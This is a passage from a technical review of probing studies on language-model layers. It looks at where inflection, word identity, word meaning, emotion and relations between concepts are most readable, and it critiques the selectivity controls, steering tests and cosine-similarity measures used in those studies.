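| Qwen2.5 7B | Word identity | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A steady fall in word identity is clearer in the encoders than in the newer decoders. Llama 3.1 8B loses only 11 points from input to output. Qwen2.5 7B has most of its loss between a quarter and half of its depth, then recovers slightly.

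In every English model, classifiers predict inflection less accurately at the last layer than at the best earlier layer. The difference is usually one to three percentage points, but in GPT-2 Small accuracy drops from 97.1 to 90.9 percent, which triples the error rate.

### What the inflection scores measure

The English inflection task has eight labels. Nouns are singular or plural, verbs are base, past or third-person forms, and adjectives are positive (the plain form, such as *big*), comparative or superlative. Each label therefore also identifies the part of speech. Singular nouns make up 36.2 percent of the words, base verbs 18.4 percent and positive adjectives 18.1 percent, so a probe that recognized only the part of speech and guessed its most common form would be right about 73 percent of the time.

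The probes clearly do better than that. Averaged over layers, the linear probes correctly classify 97 to 99 percent of plurals and 94 to 97 percent of past forms. Accuracy is lower for rare forms such as superlatives, where it ranges from 63 to 91 percent depending on the model. The English test words include only 52 superlatives.

The Chinese task hardly tests inflection. Only three of the more than 6,000 test words are plurals, and nearly all the rest are singular nouns, base verbs or plain adjectives. The accuracy of about 95 percent in the upper layers is therefore in effect a part-of-speech tagging result, and only the other five languages provide real evidence on inflection.

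Memorization could also explain much of the score at the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe reaches 0.91 on inflection there, but also 0.87 on the control task. A quarter of the way through the layers, the control score has fallen to 0.46 and the inflection score has risen to 0.97. The evidence that the states are organized by inflection is therefore much stronger from the lower-middle layers onwards than at the input.

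Li and Subramani's results from different stages of training support this reading. They probed saved versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B and found that inflection accuracy was already high in the earliest ones. Pythia's earliest version comes from the first training step, when the weights are still almost random and the model cannot have learned any grammar. But random embeddings differ from one token to another, which is enough for a probe to memorize that *walked* is a past form. Selectivity rose rapidly over the first few saved versions and then stayed near its final value, which is better evidence than accuracy for their conclusion that inflection stabilizes early in training.

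They also tried to change a word's inflection by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state. To turn a singular noun into a plural, they subtracted the average singular state from the average plural state and added a multiple of the difference to the noun's state. In most models, this changed the predicted inflection for 98 to 100 percent of the test words at every layer. They acknowledge as a limitation that the prediction came from their own linear probe, not from the model's output.

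That makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Let $w_{pl}$ and $w_{sg}$ be the probe's weights for plural and singular, *h* the original state, *v* the added vector and λ its strength. The plural's lead over the singular is then

$$(w_{pl} - w_{sg})\cdot(h + \lambda v) = (w_{pl} - w_{sg})\cdot h + \lambda\,(w_{pl} - w_{sg})\cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every word. If it is positive, a large enough λ makes the probe classify every word as plural. It will normally be positive, because the probe learned its weights from the same difference between singular and plural states. The test confirms that the two categories differ along a consistent direction, which the probe's 97 percent accuracy had more or less established already. It does not show whether the model would then write *are* instead of *is*.

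### Where other studies place inflection

Edmiston (2020), in *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages*, tested five BERT models, each trained on a single language. Linear classifiers did well on features such as number, tense, gender and case. They performed well throughout the model in English, French and Spanish, but worked best in the middle-to-late layers in German and Russian.

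Ambiguous word forms probably account for much of this difference. The German article *der* can be nominative, dative or genitive, and only the context shows which. About 26 percent of the German examples had ambiguous forms, compared with 6 percent of the Spanish ones. When Edmiston separated the case examples by the number of possible readings, scores for ambiguous forms rose markedly through the layers, while scores for unambiguous German forms did not. Li and Subramani left case and gender out of their labels and did not examine ambiguous forms separately. Their flat profiles therefore come mostly from inflections visible on the word itself and don't really contradict the rising ones.

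Edmiston also clustered the states without using labels, and in most cases the clusters matched the grammatical features hardly better than chance. A trained probe can thus read inflection easily even when inflection isn't a major source of variation among the states. Li and Subramani found an extreme case in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, where a single direction accounts for at least 90 percent of the variance because a few of the numbers in each state are enormous. Linear probes still read inflection there with 96 to 97 percent accuracy. They report in their abstract that steering is weaker in models with this kind of compression, but the only clear exception to strong steering they name in the detailed results is DeBERTa V3 Large, which compresses gradually.

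*Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021) studied multilingual encoders in English, French, German and Russian. One group of tasks was to detect whether a word is marked at all for a given feature, such as number. In the 12-layer models, scores for number and gender levelled off between layers 5 and 8, while scores for case peaked at layers 4 to 5 and then held steady. Simple counts of word fragments also did well on these tasks, so the features can often be detected from spelling alone.

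In a harder version, Mikhailov and colleagues masked the word, so the probe had to rely on what the encoder had inferred from the context. The middle-to-higher layers now did best, and scores sometimes dropped in layers 10 to 12. They suggest the training objective as a possible reason. The two versions measure different things, so a state can keep the inflection of a visible word through the last layer even if the inflection expected for a missing word becomes harder to decode.

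The clearest disagreement is over mT5. In the master's thesis *Morphological Knowledge in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Dang probed mT5 and its variant ByT5 for number, tense, case and gender in 17 languages, and concluded that the middle and late layers encode morphology. Li and Subramani's linear probes on mT5 reach 93 to 97 percent in all six languages by a quarter of the way through the model. In Turkish, they then fall from 97 percent to 88 percent at the last layer.

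The choice of tasks probably explains part of the conflict. Dang included case and gender and used a separate task for each feature, so recognizing the part of speech did not raise the score. The choice of tasks can't easily explain the Turkish decline, however. Dang's "late" layers belong to the encoder, which only processes the input text. The decoder makes the predictions, so these results do not describe the layers just before a model's output.

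*Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) compares mT5, which reads word fragments, with ByT5, which reads single bytes, roughly one per letter. Dang, Raviv and Galke found that morphology becomes readable in earlier layers in mT5, but that the two models end up about equally good. The delay in ByT5 makes sense, because the last byte of *walked* is only a *d*, which the model has to combine with the preceding letters to recognize the ending. The paper treats the tokenizer as the key difference between the models, but the encoders also differ in depth, with 12 layers in the mT5 tested and 18 in the ByT5, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tokenization.

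Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for grammatical information without choosing the labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages, including German and Italian. They found 540, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early to middle layers.

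One language model interpreted each feature by writing a description of it from texts in which it was active. A second model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in new texts. Its median accuracy was about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The descriptions can be very broad. The description of one English feature in the last layer covers numbers, dates, conjunctions, punctuation and proper nouns, and another combines idioms, filler words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

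Such descriptions are weak evidence about where a model handles inflection. Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active on more than 10 percent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 percent of its examples, which would exclude a feature for German superlatives or the Italian subjunctive. They also analysed what each feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, not the stream's full contents. Language-specific features could therefore be concentrated in late layers even if inflection is readable at every layer. Their intervention has an advantage over Li and Subramani's steering because they measured its effect on the model's own predictions. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages.

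Inflection can become less accessible in a model's last layers, as one study of a speech model shows. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difference between the model's representations of *shirt* and *shirts* also leads from *cheese* to *cheeses*. This worked best in the intermediate layers of a 12-layer model and considerably worse in the last ones. The study used different input and a different test from the text studies, so the contrast with them is only suggestive.

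### Why word identity becomes harder to read

Li and Subramani report that accuracy in predicting word identity falls most sharply for Turkish, from an average of 0.95 to 0.25 with linear probes. Their results for individual models do not support this. The Turkish linear probes end between 0.61 and 0.80. Only the MLP probes end near 0.25 (between 0.23 and 0.44), and they start between 0.46 and 0.60, well below 0.95.

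The next table averages the linear results over the six models for each language. It starts at a quarter of the depth because the input scores are misleading for many models. In Russian, for example, Qwen2.5 7B's score rises from 0.32 at the input to 0.96 at a quarter of the depth. This is probably because its tokenizer splits many Russian words, and the last fragment does not identify the word until attention has added information from the earlier ones.

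| Language | Forms per dictionary word | Accuracy at quarter depth | Accuracy at last layer | Selectivity at half depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| German | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| French | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Turkish loses 22 points, about as much as French and Chinese, while German loses 28. These figures are not evidence that languages with rich inflection lose word identity faster.

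The comparison between word identity and inflection is also uneven. The English data contain about 55,000 words, with 7,848 dictionary words but only eight inflection labels. That is an average of seven examples per dictionary word and nearly 7,000 per inflection. If deeper layers mix more context into each state, the states for different occurrences of *walk* would spread out, and seven examples may be too few for a classifier to find what they have in common. With thousands of alternatives, even a small shift can also bring a state closer to the wrong word, but it would rarely make a past tense resemble a plural. Li and Subramani note that rare words account for most of the errors and that task difficulty could explain part of the gap.

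Li and Subramani describe the selectivity of word identity as close to zero, and take this to mean that surface correlations produce most of the high accuracy in the early layers. But the control task is too similar to the real task to support that conclusion, most of all in Chinese. The 11,237 Chinese word forms belong to 11,184 dictionary words, so the control task merely renames the dictionary words and selectivity has to be about zero. Selectivity rises with the number of forms per word from Chinese to Russian, but Turkish doesn't fit this pattern, so the number of forms cannot be the whole explanation.

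The two scores behind the selectivity figures are more informative than the figures themselves. In English, Llama 3.1 8B starts at 0.86 on word identity and 0.87 on the control task, so at the input it is as easy to group word forms at random as to group *walk* with *walked*. By the last layer, word identity has dropped to 0.75, while the control score has dropped about twice as much, to 0.63. Much of the decline is therefore a loss of the exact word form, and the forms of one word have become easier to group relative to arbitrary sets. Training has a similar effect: in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, word-identity accuracy is highest in the early saved versions and then declines, while its selectivity gradually increases.

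*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), a single-author preprint, provides independent evidence that input embeddings represent forms more than dictionary words. In six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters, the nearest neighbours of a word's embedding were mostly typographic variants. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of *run* were all versions of *run* with different capitals, spacing or punctuation, rather than *running*, *runner* or *ran*. Nearest neighbours reveal only part of what an embedding contains, but the result fits the equal scores at Llama's input. Classifiers may achieve high word-identity accuracy in the first layers largely by recognizing each spelling and learning its label.

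When Li and Subramani probed the outputs of the attention heads instead of the residual stream, word-identity accuracy in the middle layers was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the stream. Inflection accuracy remained at 0.7 or above in both. Attention seems to add relatively little information about which word is present. The stream probably carries most of that information forward from the input as the layers add other information, which may explain why word identity lasts as long as it does.

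### Does word identity become non-linear?

Li and Subramani also write that word identity becomes "increasingly non-linear" deeper in the network. If so, an MLP's lead over a linear probe should grow with depth. In BERT Base it does at first, from 5 points of accuracy at the input to 16 at three quarters of the depth. But at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe reaches 0.75 and the MLP 0.57, and for Qwen2.5 7B the scores are 0.78 and 0.51.

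The paper's own summary measure, the linear separability gap, does not support the claim either. The gap is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's, and for word identity it is mostly negative at all depths, with Turkish as the main exception. By this measure, the MLP's extra power goes into memorizing. The results therefore show that word identity becomes harder to read, but not that it changes into a non-linear code.

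They don't rule out such a code either. An MLP with 64 hidden units compresses each state into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of words. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP identifies only 7.5 percent of the words correctly, while the linear probe identifies 53 percent from the same states. The MLP failed to learn the task even though the information is clearly there. A larger or better-trained one might recover more than either probe did. The gap is also a difference between two selectivity scores, so the problems with the control task affect it too.

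### From word identity to word meaning

A word's input embedding identifies the word but not its sense. The embedding of *bank*, for example, is the same in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Later layers can add the sense from context, and this change could make the word harder for a classifier to identify even as information about its meaning increases.

At the other end of the model, the probes' mistakes could help distinguish a loss of the exact word from a loss of meaning, but Li and Subramani sort them by part of speech, inflection and frequency, not by closeness in meaning. In their accuracy scores, mistaking *walk* for *stroll* counts the same as mistaking it for *invoice*.

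## Classifier studies of word meaning and relations between words

Beyond word identity, some classifier studies use labels that depend on meaning, such as how concrete a word is, whether an object is edible, or whether two things are related.

Probes usually predict these properties most accurately from a layer before the final one. In decoders, accuracy declines very consistently after that peak, though often only slightly. It is harder to explain why accuracy peaks in deeper layers for some properties than for others, because the properties that seem more abstract also tend to be harder to predict or to depend on words further back in the text.

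### Fifty-eight properties of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff took human data on 9,966 English words from psychNorms, a collection that combines dozens of psychological studies. They chose words for which as many as possible of the 58 features had values. Sorted by what they measure, the features fall into these groups:

| What the features measure | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What a word refers to or evokes | 21 | concreteness, pleasantness (valence), emotional intensity (arousal), smell, hand movements |
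| How people encounter it | 21 | frequency, variety of contexts, familiarity, age of learning |
| How people respond to it in experiments | 14 | speed of recognizing it as a word, speed of reading it aloud |
| Other | 2 | number of words with similar meanings, resemblance between form and meaning |

Only the first group clearly measures meaning, so averages over all 58 features describe word knowledge broadly, most of which isn't semantic.

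The ten models are five encoders with 24 layers each, including BERT Large and RoBERTa Large, and five decoders with 24 to 64 layers. For each feature, model, layer and extraction method, Tikhomirova and Wulff drew ten random subsets of 4,000 words. They fitted five ridge regressions per subset, each on four fifths of the words, and tested them on the rest. They then averaged the 50 scores.

Context improved the results for every feature, raising median selectivity by 0.112 compared with presenting the word alone. Averaging a word's states over 50 web sentences worked better than placing the word in a question about its meaning, although Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference always justifies the extra computation.

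Context also changed the shape of the profiles. Isolated words gave uneven curves with later peaks, while words in context kept 80 to 90 percent of their peak selectivity through large parts of the network. A researcher who tested only isolated words would place the same information deeper, and in a narrower band of layers, than one who tested words in sentences.

The human ratings apply to a word in general, and averaging hidden states over 50 sentences removes most of the information specific to any one sentence. These scores therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes the senses of *bank*. Other researchers have tested this in Llama 2 by measuring distances between hidden states.

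### How large the late decline is

No feature had its highest selectivity in the final layer of any model. The next table covers all the late layers (the last fifth of each model).

| | Decoders, selectivity | Decoders, raw R² | Encoders, selectivity | Encoders, raw R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers that are late | 0.86% | 0.52% | 7.41% | 29.66% |
| Mean drop from the best layer | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.027 |

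The percentages match counts of 5, 3, 43 and 172 out of 580, the number of combinations of 58 features, five models and two extraction methods. The figures therefore probably leave out isolated words.

If the best layers were spread evenly through the models, about 20 percent of them would be late. In decoders, the share is close to zero by both selectivity and raw R². In encoders, late layers are seldom best by selectivity, but by raw R² they are best more often than an even spread would predict.

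The control task causes this disagreement. Selectivity is a layer's score minus its control score on shuffled ratings. The control scores are negative, so a layer gains selectivity when its probe overfits badly to the shuffled ratings. In an invented example, layer 15 of an encoder scores 0.60 with a control of −0.12, and layer 22 scores 0.62 with a control of −0.06. Layer 22 predicts the human ratings better, but layer 15 has the higher selectivity, 0.72 against 0.68.

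Raw R² seems the better guide to which layer predicts human ratings best, because memorizing words cannot help the probe here. By that measure, the late layers of encoders lose less than 0.03 on average and include the best layer in three of ten cases. The evidence for a general late decline therefore comes mainly from the decoders. But in four of the five decoders, each hidden state has more than 5,000 dimensions, while each probe is fit on only 3,200 words, so their scores depend heavily on how well the ridge penalty controls overfitting.

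Even in decoders, the low share of best layers makes the decline look larger than it is, because a late layer that always scored slightly below the best one would never count as best. A drop of 0.07 is 10% of a peak of 0.70, or 20% of a peak of 0.35. This is noticeable but leaves most of the information easy to read. However, 0.07 is an average over the last fifth of the layers, so the drop at the final layer may be larger.

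Models also differ considerably. RoBERTa Large has a broad profile, whereas Qwen3-32B has a sharp peak in its middle layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that such differences between individual models mattered more than whether a model was an encoder or a decoder. They still suggest that architecture may explain why studies of encoders report a gradual progression from surface to meaning, while studies of decoders report a peak in the middle. This explanation is incomplete at best, because Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that the middle layers of transformers, including the encoder BERT, worked best across their tasks.

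### Emotion in whole texts

The late decline is even smaller for the emotional tone of whole texts. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, collected more than 400,000 Reddit-style English texts, each labeled with one of six emotions or as neutral. They trained MLP probes at five depths of two decoders. The seven labels are equally common in the test set, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.14.

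| Relative depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 0.636 | 0.736 |
| 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.776 |
| 0.75 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| 1.00 | 0.788 | 0.767 |

The probes use the last token of the prompt, which is part of the chat format and is the same for every text. Its embedding therefore cannot contain information about emotion, so the steep rise after the input must come from attention moving information to that position.

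At the last layer, accuracy is about 0.01 below the best score in both models. This drop is probably real, since a test set of roughly 21,000 texts gives each score a sampling error of about 0.003, but it has little practical importance. Because accuracy was measured at only five depths, the true peak for Qwen3-4B could lie anywhere between half depth and the end. Zhang and Zhong's description of emotion as peaking "mid-network" therefore fits Llama better than Qwen.

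A larger problem is that Qwen3-32B assigned all the labels and also wrote or rewrote about two fifths of the texts, including more than three quarters of the fear texts. A probe could partly succeed by detecting how Qwen3-32B writes when asked to express fear. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge this circularity as a limitation.

They also prompted the models to name the emotion each text expressed. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B both gave the reference label about 76 percent of the time, close to the 79 and 77 percent that final-layer probes reached in the same comparison. The models can therefore still use information about emotion in their answers, at least when the prompt calls for it.

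### Frequency before concreteness

Tikhomirova and Wulff found that frequency and other measures of word use tend to peak in earlier layers than concreteness, valence and social meaning. To test whether the order is similar across models, they ranked the features in each model by their centre of mass across the layers and correlated the rankings between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models have the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. With vectors averaged over sentences, the correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture.

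This partly supports the view that deeper layers are more abstract. Word frequency, a property of the word itself, is most accessible in earlier layers, while pleasantness and concreteness, which are properties of what the word refers to, are most accessible in later ones.

This supports only the order, however, because both kinds of information are most accessible before the final layer. The centre of mass can also exaggerate the distance between two properties if their profiles are nearly flat. Since none of the 58 features is grammatical, the order does not show that inflection or syntax comes before meaning.

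It is also unclear how many separate properties the order contains. Frequent words are usually familiar, and people learn them early and recognize them quickly. The agreement between models remained when Tikhomirova and Wulff removed the features counted from text corpora (frequency and variety of contexts). But the comparison still included ratings of familiarity and age of learning, which partly reflect frequency.

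### Items, relations and analogies

Bogdan compared properties that involve one, two or four items. The single-item experiments used 300 objects and 20 features that people had listed for them. Llama-3.2-3B received texts such as "An apple", and a classifier for each feature predicted from the word's hidden state whether the object had that feature, such as being edible. Accuracy peaked in early layers (2 to 7 of 28) rather than at the embedding.

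For relations between two items, which peak in layers 8 to 12, Bogdan used three tests:

- For 342 pairs of an object and a scene, people had rated how likely they were to find the object there. Regressions predicted these ratings from texts such as "In a farm, a tractor". The test objects were new to the regression, so it couldn't just learn which objects turn up everywhere.
- For 60 pairs of words such as *church* and *organ*, a classifier predicted whether people considered the words related.
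- In texts that paired a food with an animal, such as "A leaf and a deer", a classifier predicted whether the animal would eat the food. It trained on plant-eaters and was then tested on meat-eaters, or the reverse.

The food test is the strictest because the correct answers reverse between training and testing. A deer eats leaves but not meat, and a lion does the opposite. A classifier that only learned that leaves mean "yes" would fail, so success requires information about the relation between the food and the animal.

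For analogies, Bogdan generated 50 examples with chatbots, including "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Some invalid versions swapped words between the pairs, putting *seed* beside *chicken*. A classifier can reject these by detecting that one pair doesn't fit. Harder versions reversed only the second pair, giving "a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". The words in each pair are still related, so detecting the error requires comparing the directions of the two relations. Analogies were most readable in layers 10 to 15, which largely overlaps the range for two-item relations.

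The datasets are small for such fine distinctions. With 60 word pairs, each additional correct answer raises accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If a classifier gets about three quarters of the pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is around 5.6 points. Errors partly cancel when layers are compared on the same pairs, but a peak at layer 10 is still hard to tell apart from one at layer 12. The gap between single items and relations is more credible than the gap between relations and analogies because it is wider and appears in several tests. Bogdan worked alone and used a different dataset for each level, so independent replication is important.

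Accuracy on single items complicates the hierarchy because it fell after its early peak but rose again in the last few layers. Bogdan suggests that the model returns to less abstract information to predict the next word. The best layers were still early, so this doesn't contradict the decline in Tikhomirova and Wulff's decoders, but it shows that accuracy doesn't always keep falling until the last layer.

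The other complication is tense. The difference between past, present and future was most readable in layers 3 to 5, within the range where the meanings of single items were also most readable. The difference between simple and perfect tense, as in *walked* and *has walked*, became more readable up to layer 14 and then levelled off. Bogdan considered the results on grammar inconclusive, and they don't show that grammar and word meaning occupy separate stages.

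### Longer texts and a larger model

Bogdan then placed about 100 words of filler after each original text and trained the classifiers on the last word of the filler. The classifiers still performed well above chance, but now did best in deeper layers. Placing the filler before the original text had almost no effect. The change therefore came from the distance between the relevant words and the word whose state the classifier read, not from the length of the text.

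The result also shows that deep layers can carry specific details from far back in a text. Whether two objects in the first sentence are related is still just as specific a fact after a passage about peeling onions. Bogdan concludes that deeper layers may compress earlier information without making it more abstract.

In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, relations and analogies each had two peaks. These were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. Relative depth makes the two models easier to compare:

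| Model | Information | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | Single items | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two-item relations | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Analogies | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 80 layers | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |
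| Llama-3.3-70B | Relations and analogies before filler | about 33–35 | 0.41–0.44 |

The large model's second peak falls at nearly the same relative depth as the small model's single peak for relations, so the first peak needs explaining. The dip between the two peaks coincides with a rise in information from before the filler. Bogdan offers two possible explanations, but the experiments do not show which is correct. One hierarchy might process short stretches of text and feed a second one that covers the wider context, or the model might use the wider context to update what it computed at the first peak.

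Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the larger model had also been trained to follow instructions and the smaller one had not, so the comparison does not isolate size. Information from before the filler is most readable at a deeper layer than information from the current phrase, but that layer is still before the middle of the large model.

### Concept depth

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on nine decoders from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families. Their nine datasets cover facts, emotions and reasoning, with a yes-or-no label for each whole text. They mark two points on each profile, using the ratio of a layer's accuracy to that of the layer before:

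$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy at layer *i*. The jumping point is the relative depth of the first layer where $\beta_i$ is at least 1.1, meaning that accuracy rises by at least a tenth from one layer to the next. The converging point is supposed to mark where accuracy levels off, and Jin and colleagues define it as the last layer where $\beta_i$ differs from 1 by less than 0.03. Taken literally, this definition puts the converging point near the end whenever accuracy is flat in the final layers, even if it stopped rising much earlier. Their description of early convergence makes sense only if they used the first such layer instead.

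The way Jin and colleagues classify tasks is a more serious problem. They call a dataset easy if probes reach high accuracy in the initial or middle layers, and complex if probes do so only in deeper layers or not at all. The finding that complex tasks need deeper layers therefore follows from their definition.

They also measured difficulty by prompting three chat models to answer the questions, and report that the results agree with the probe results. The table compares six of the datasets, with the probe results for Llama 2 13B. All scores are percentages.

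| Dataset | Category | Prompting | First layer | Quarter depth | Half depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Easy | 92.0 | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Sarcasm | Easy | 66.0 | 69.2 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 91.0 |
| CommonClaim | Easy | 64.9 | 74.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Counterfact | Complex | 71.3 | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 76.0 |
| StrategyQA | Complex | 69.7 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
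| Coinflip | Complex | 59.2 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 64.5 |

Sarcasm and CommonClaim are classed as easy, although the chat models did worse on them than on Counterfact and StrategyQA. For CommonClaim, which contains statements that people judged to be common knowledge or not, the easy label is probably an artefact. Jin and colleagues interpret the nearly flat accuracy from the first layer onward as early understanding, but the first-layer probe has an F1 score of only 0.034. F1 is high only if a probe finds most positive examples and is usually right when it labels an example positive. The first-layer probe therefore assigns nearly every statement to the more common category, and is right about three quarters of the time. By half depth, F1 has risen to 0.515 while accuracy has barely changed.

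These figures give the proposal some support. Between a quarter and half of the model's depth, accuracy rises by 29.5 points on Coinflip and 8.7 on StrategyQA, but by less than one point on Cities. A Coinflip text describes several people who each flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks whether the coin is still heads up. StrategyQA questions also require steps that the text doesn't spell out, and tasks with more steps might well need more layers.

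"Deeper" here means closer to the middle layers, not the late ones. None of the six tasks has higher accuracy at any reported depth past the middle than at the middle itself. The three complex tasks lose the most accuracy by the end, and accuracy on Coinflip falls by 18 points.

### Difficulty and abstraction

Two of the fact datasets help separate difficulty from abstraction. A false statement in Cities places the city of Lodz in the Dominican Republic, while one in Counterfact places Kanata South Ward in Wisconsin. Both statements are about where a place is and are equally abstract, but the second requires rarer knowledge. Yet Jin and colleagues classify Cities as easy and Counterfact as complex, and probes improve over more layers on Counterfact than on Cities.

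Their tests with noise are better controlled because the task stays the same. They put a meaningless string, either "aaa" or "bbb", before each text and probed Gemma-2B for sarcasm and for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy then took more layers to level off. Reducing the model's weights to 8-bit precision had a similar effect. Neither change makes sarcasm more abstract, so the extra depth must have another cause.

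Within a family, larger models tended to reach their plateau for the same concept at an earlier relative depth. This suggests that the depth depends on the model's capability as well as on how abstract the concept is.

Bogdan's filler test adds distance as a third factor, which raises doubts about the order from items to relations to analogies. The classifier for single items reads the state at the item itself, but the model has to bring in information from the other item to judge a relation, and from three earlier words to judge an analogy. The number of items, the distance and the difficulty all increase together, so the order does not show which of them moves the peak to deeper layers.

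Difficulty, distance and capability can therefore shift a profile even when abstraction stays the same. To show that abstraction has a separate effect, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the other factors constant. Tikhomirova and Wulff come closest, because all their features describe single words and they use the same probes and pool of words throughout. But some of their features are easier to predict than others. A fairer comparison would match features by their highest R² and test whether the more semantic ones still peak later.

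A study could also test abstraction directly by training a probe on one kind of example and testing it on another where superficial clues fail. Bogdan's food test comes close to this. Accuracy on it peaked around layer 10, no deeper than on the simpler tests of whether two things are related.

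## Tests of meaning by distance between representations

Instead of training a probe, researchers can test whether two hidden states are closer together when the words or texts behind them mean the same thing. The two methods can disagree about the same layer because a linear probe can pick out one weak pattern in a state and ignore the rest, whereas the distance between two states depends on all of their numbers. For example, probes easily detected inflection in the states that Edmiston clustered, although the clusters hardly reflected it. A layer that does badly on a distance test may therefore still contain the meaning if other information dominates the distances.

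Researchers can use distance tests to separate meaning from wording by choosing pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. In the main studies, the final layer is not reliably the best, and the middle layers are among the best in some studies and among the worst in others.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

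Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. These values are easy to interpret when a layer's states point in all directions about equally, but transformer states usually don't. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that in almost all layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, the states of all words lie within a narrow cone. This is called anisotropy.

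The cone generally gets narrower in higher layers, although BERT's last layer is much less anisotropic than the one before it. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words is almost 1, so a raw similarity of 0.95 there is weak evidence that two words are similar in meaning. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that GPT-2's word vectors mainly share one direction, while those of BERT and ELECTRA share several.

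Comparing each pair's similarity with the layer's average may not correct for anisotropy, because the common direction does not raise every similarity by the same amount and can hide the differences that matter. In this invented example, the first number in each state is large for all words and varies for reasons unrelated to meaning, while the second tracks the sense of *bank*.

| Occurrence of *bank* | Raw state | Standardized state |
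|---|---|---|
| Riverbank, first text | (10, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Riverbank, second text | (4, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Financial bank | (10, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.4) |

The raw similarity is 0.989 between the two riverbanks but 0.993 between the first riverbank and the financial bank, so the wrong pair looks closer. Standardization subtracts each dimension's average over many words and divides by its standard deviation. With averages of 8 and 0 and standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, the similarity becomes 0.76 between the two riverbanks and −0.42 between the first riverbank and the financial bank.

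### Word senses in Llama 2

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied this correction to Llama 2, a decoder with 32 layers. They used the word-in-context task, which is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both sentences always contain the word, so recognizing it doesn't help.

At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the word's two states and answered "same meaning" if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They chose each layer's threshold using 638 sentence pairs and tested it on 1,400 others. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and people reach about 80 percent.

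A decoder is at a disadvantage here because it can't use the words that come after the one being tested. In "the bank of the river", its state at *bank* has only *the* as context. Liu, Kong and colleagues therefore also repeated each sentence and read the word's state in the second copy, by which point the model had processed the full sentence. In a third version, they put the sentence into a prompt that ended with "'bank' means in one word:" and read the state at the colon.

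| Model and state | Best layer, raw | Accuracy, raw (%) | Best layer, standardized | Accuracy, standardized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, word in a single sentence | 6 of 32 | 60.9 | 11 of 32 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, word in a repeated sentence | 9 of 32 | 64.5 | 8 of 32 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, colon after the prompt | 28 of 32 | 71.1 | 21 of 32 | 72.7 |
| BERT Large, word in a single sentence | 23 of 24 | 67.8 | 22 of 24 | 71.0 |

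Llama 2's representations at the word itself separate senses best about a quarter to a third of the way through the layers. Accuracy then declines, but it is still above 50 percent at the last layer, so some information about the sense still affects the distances there.

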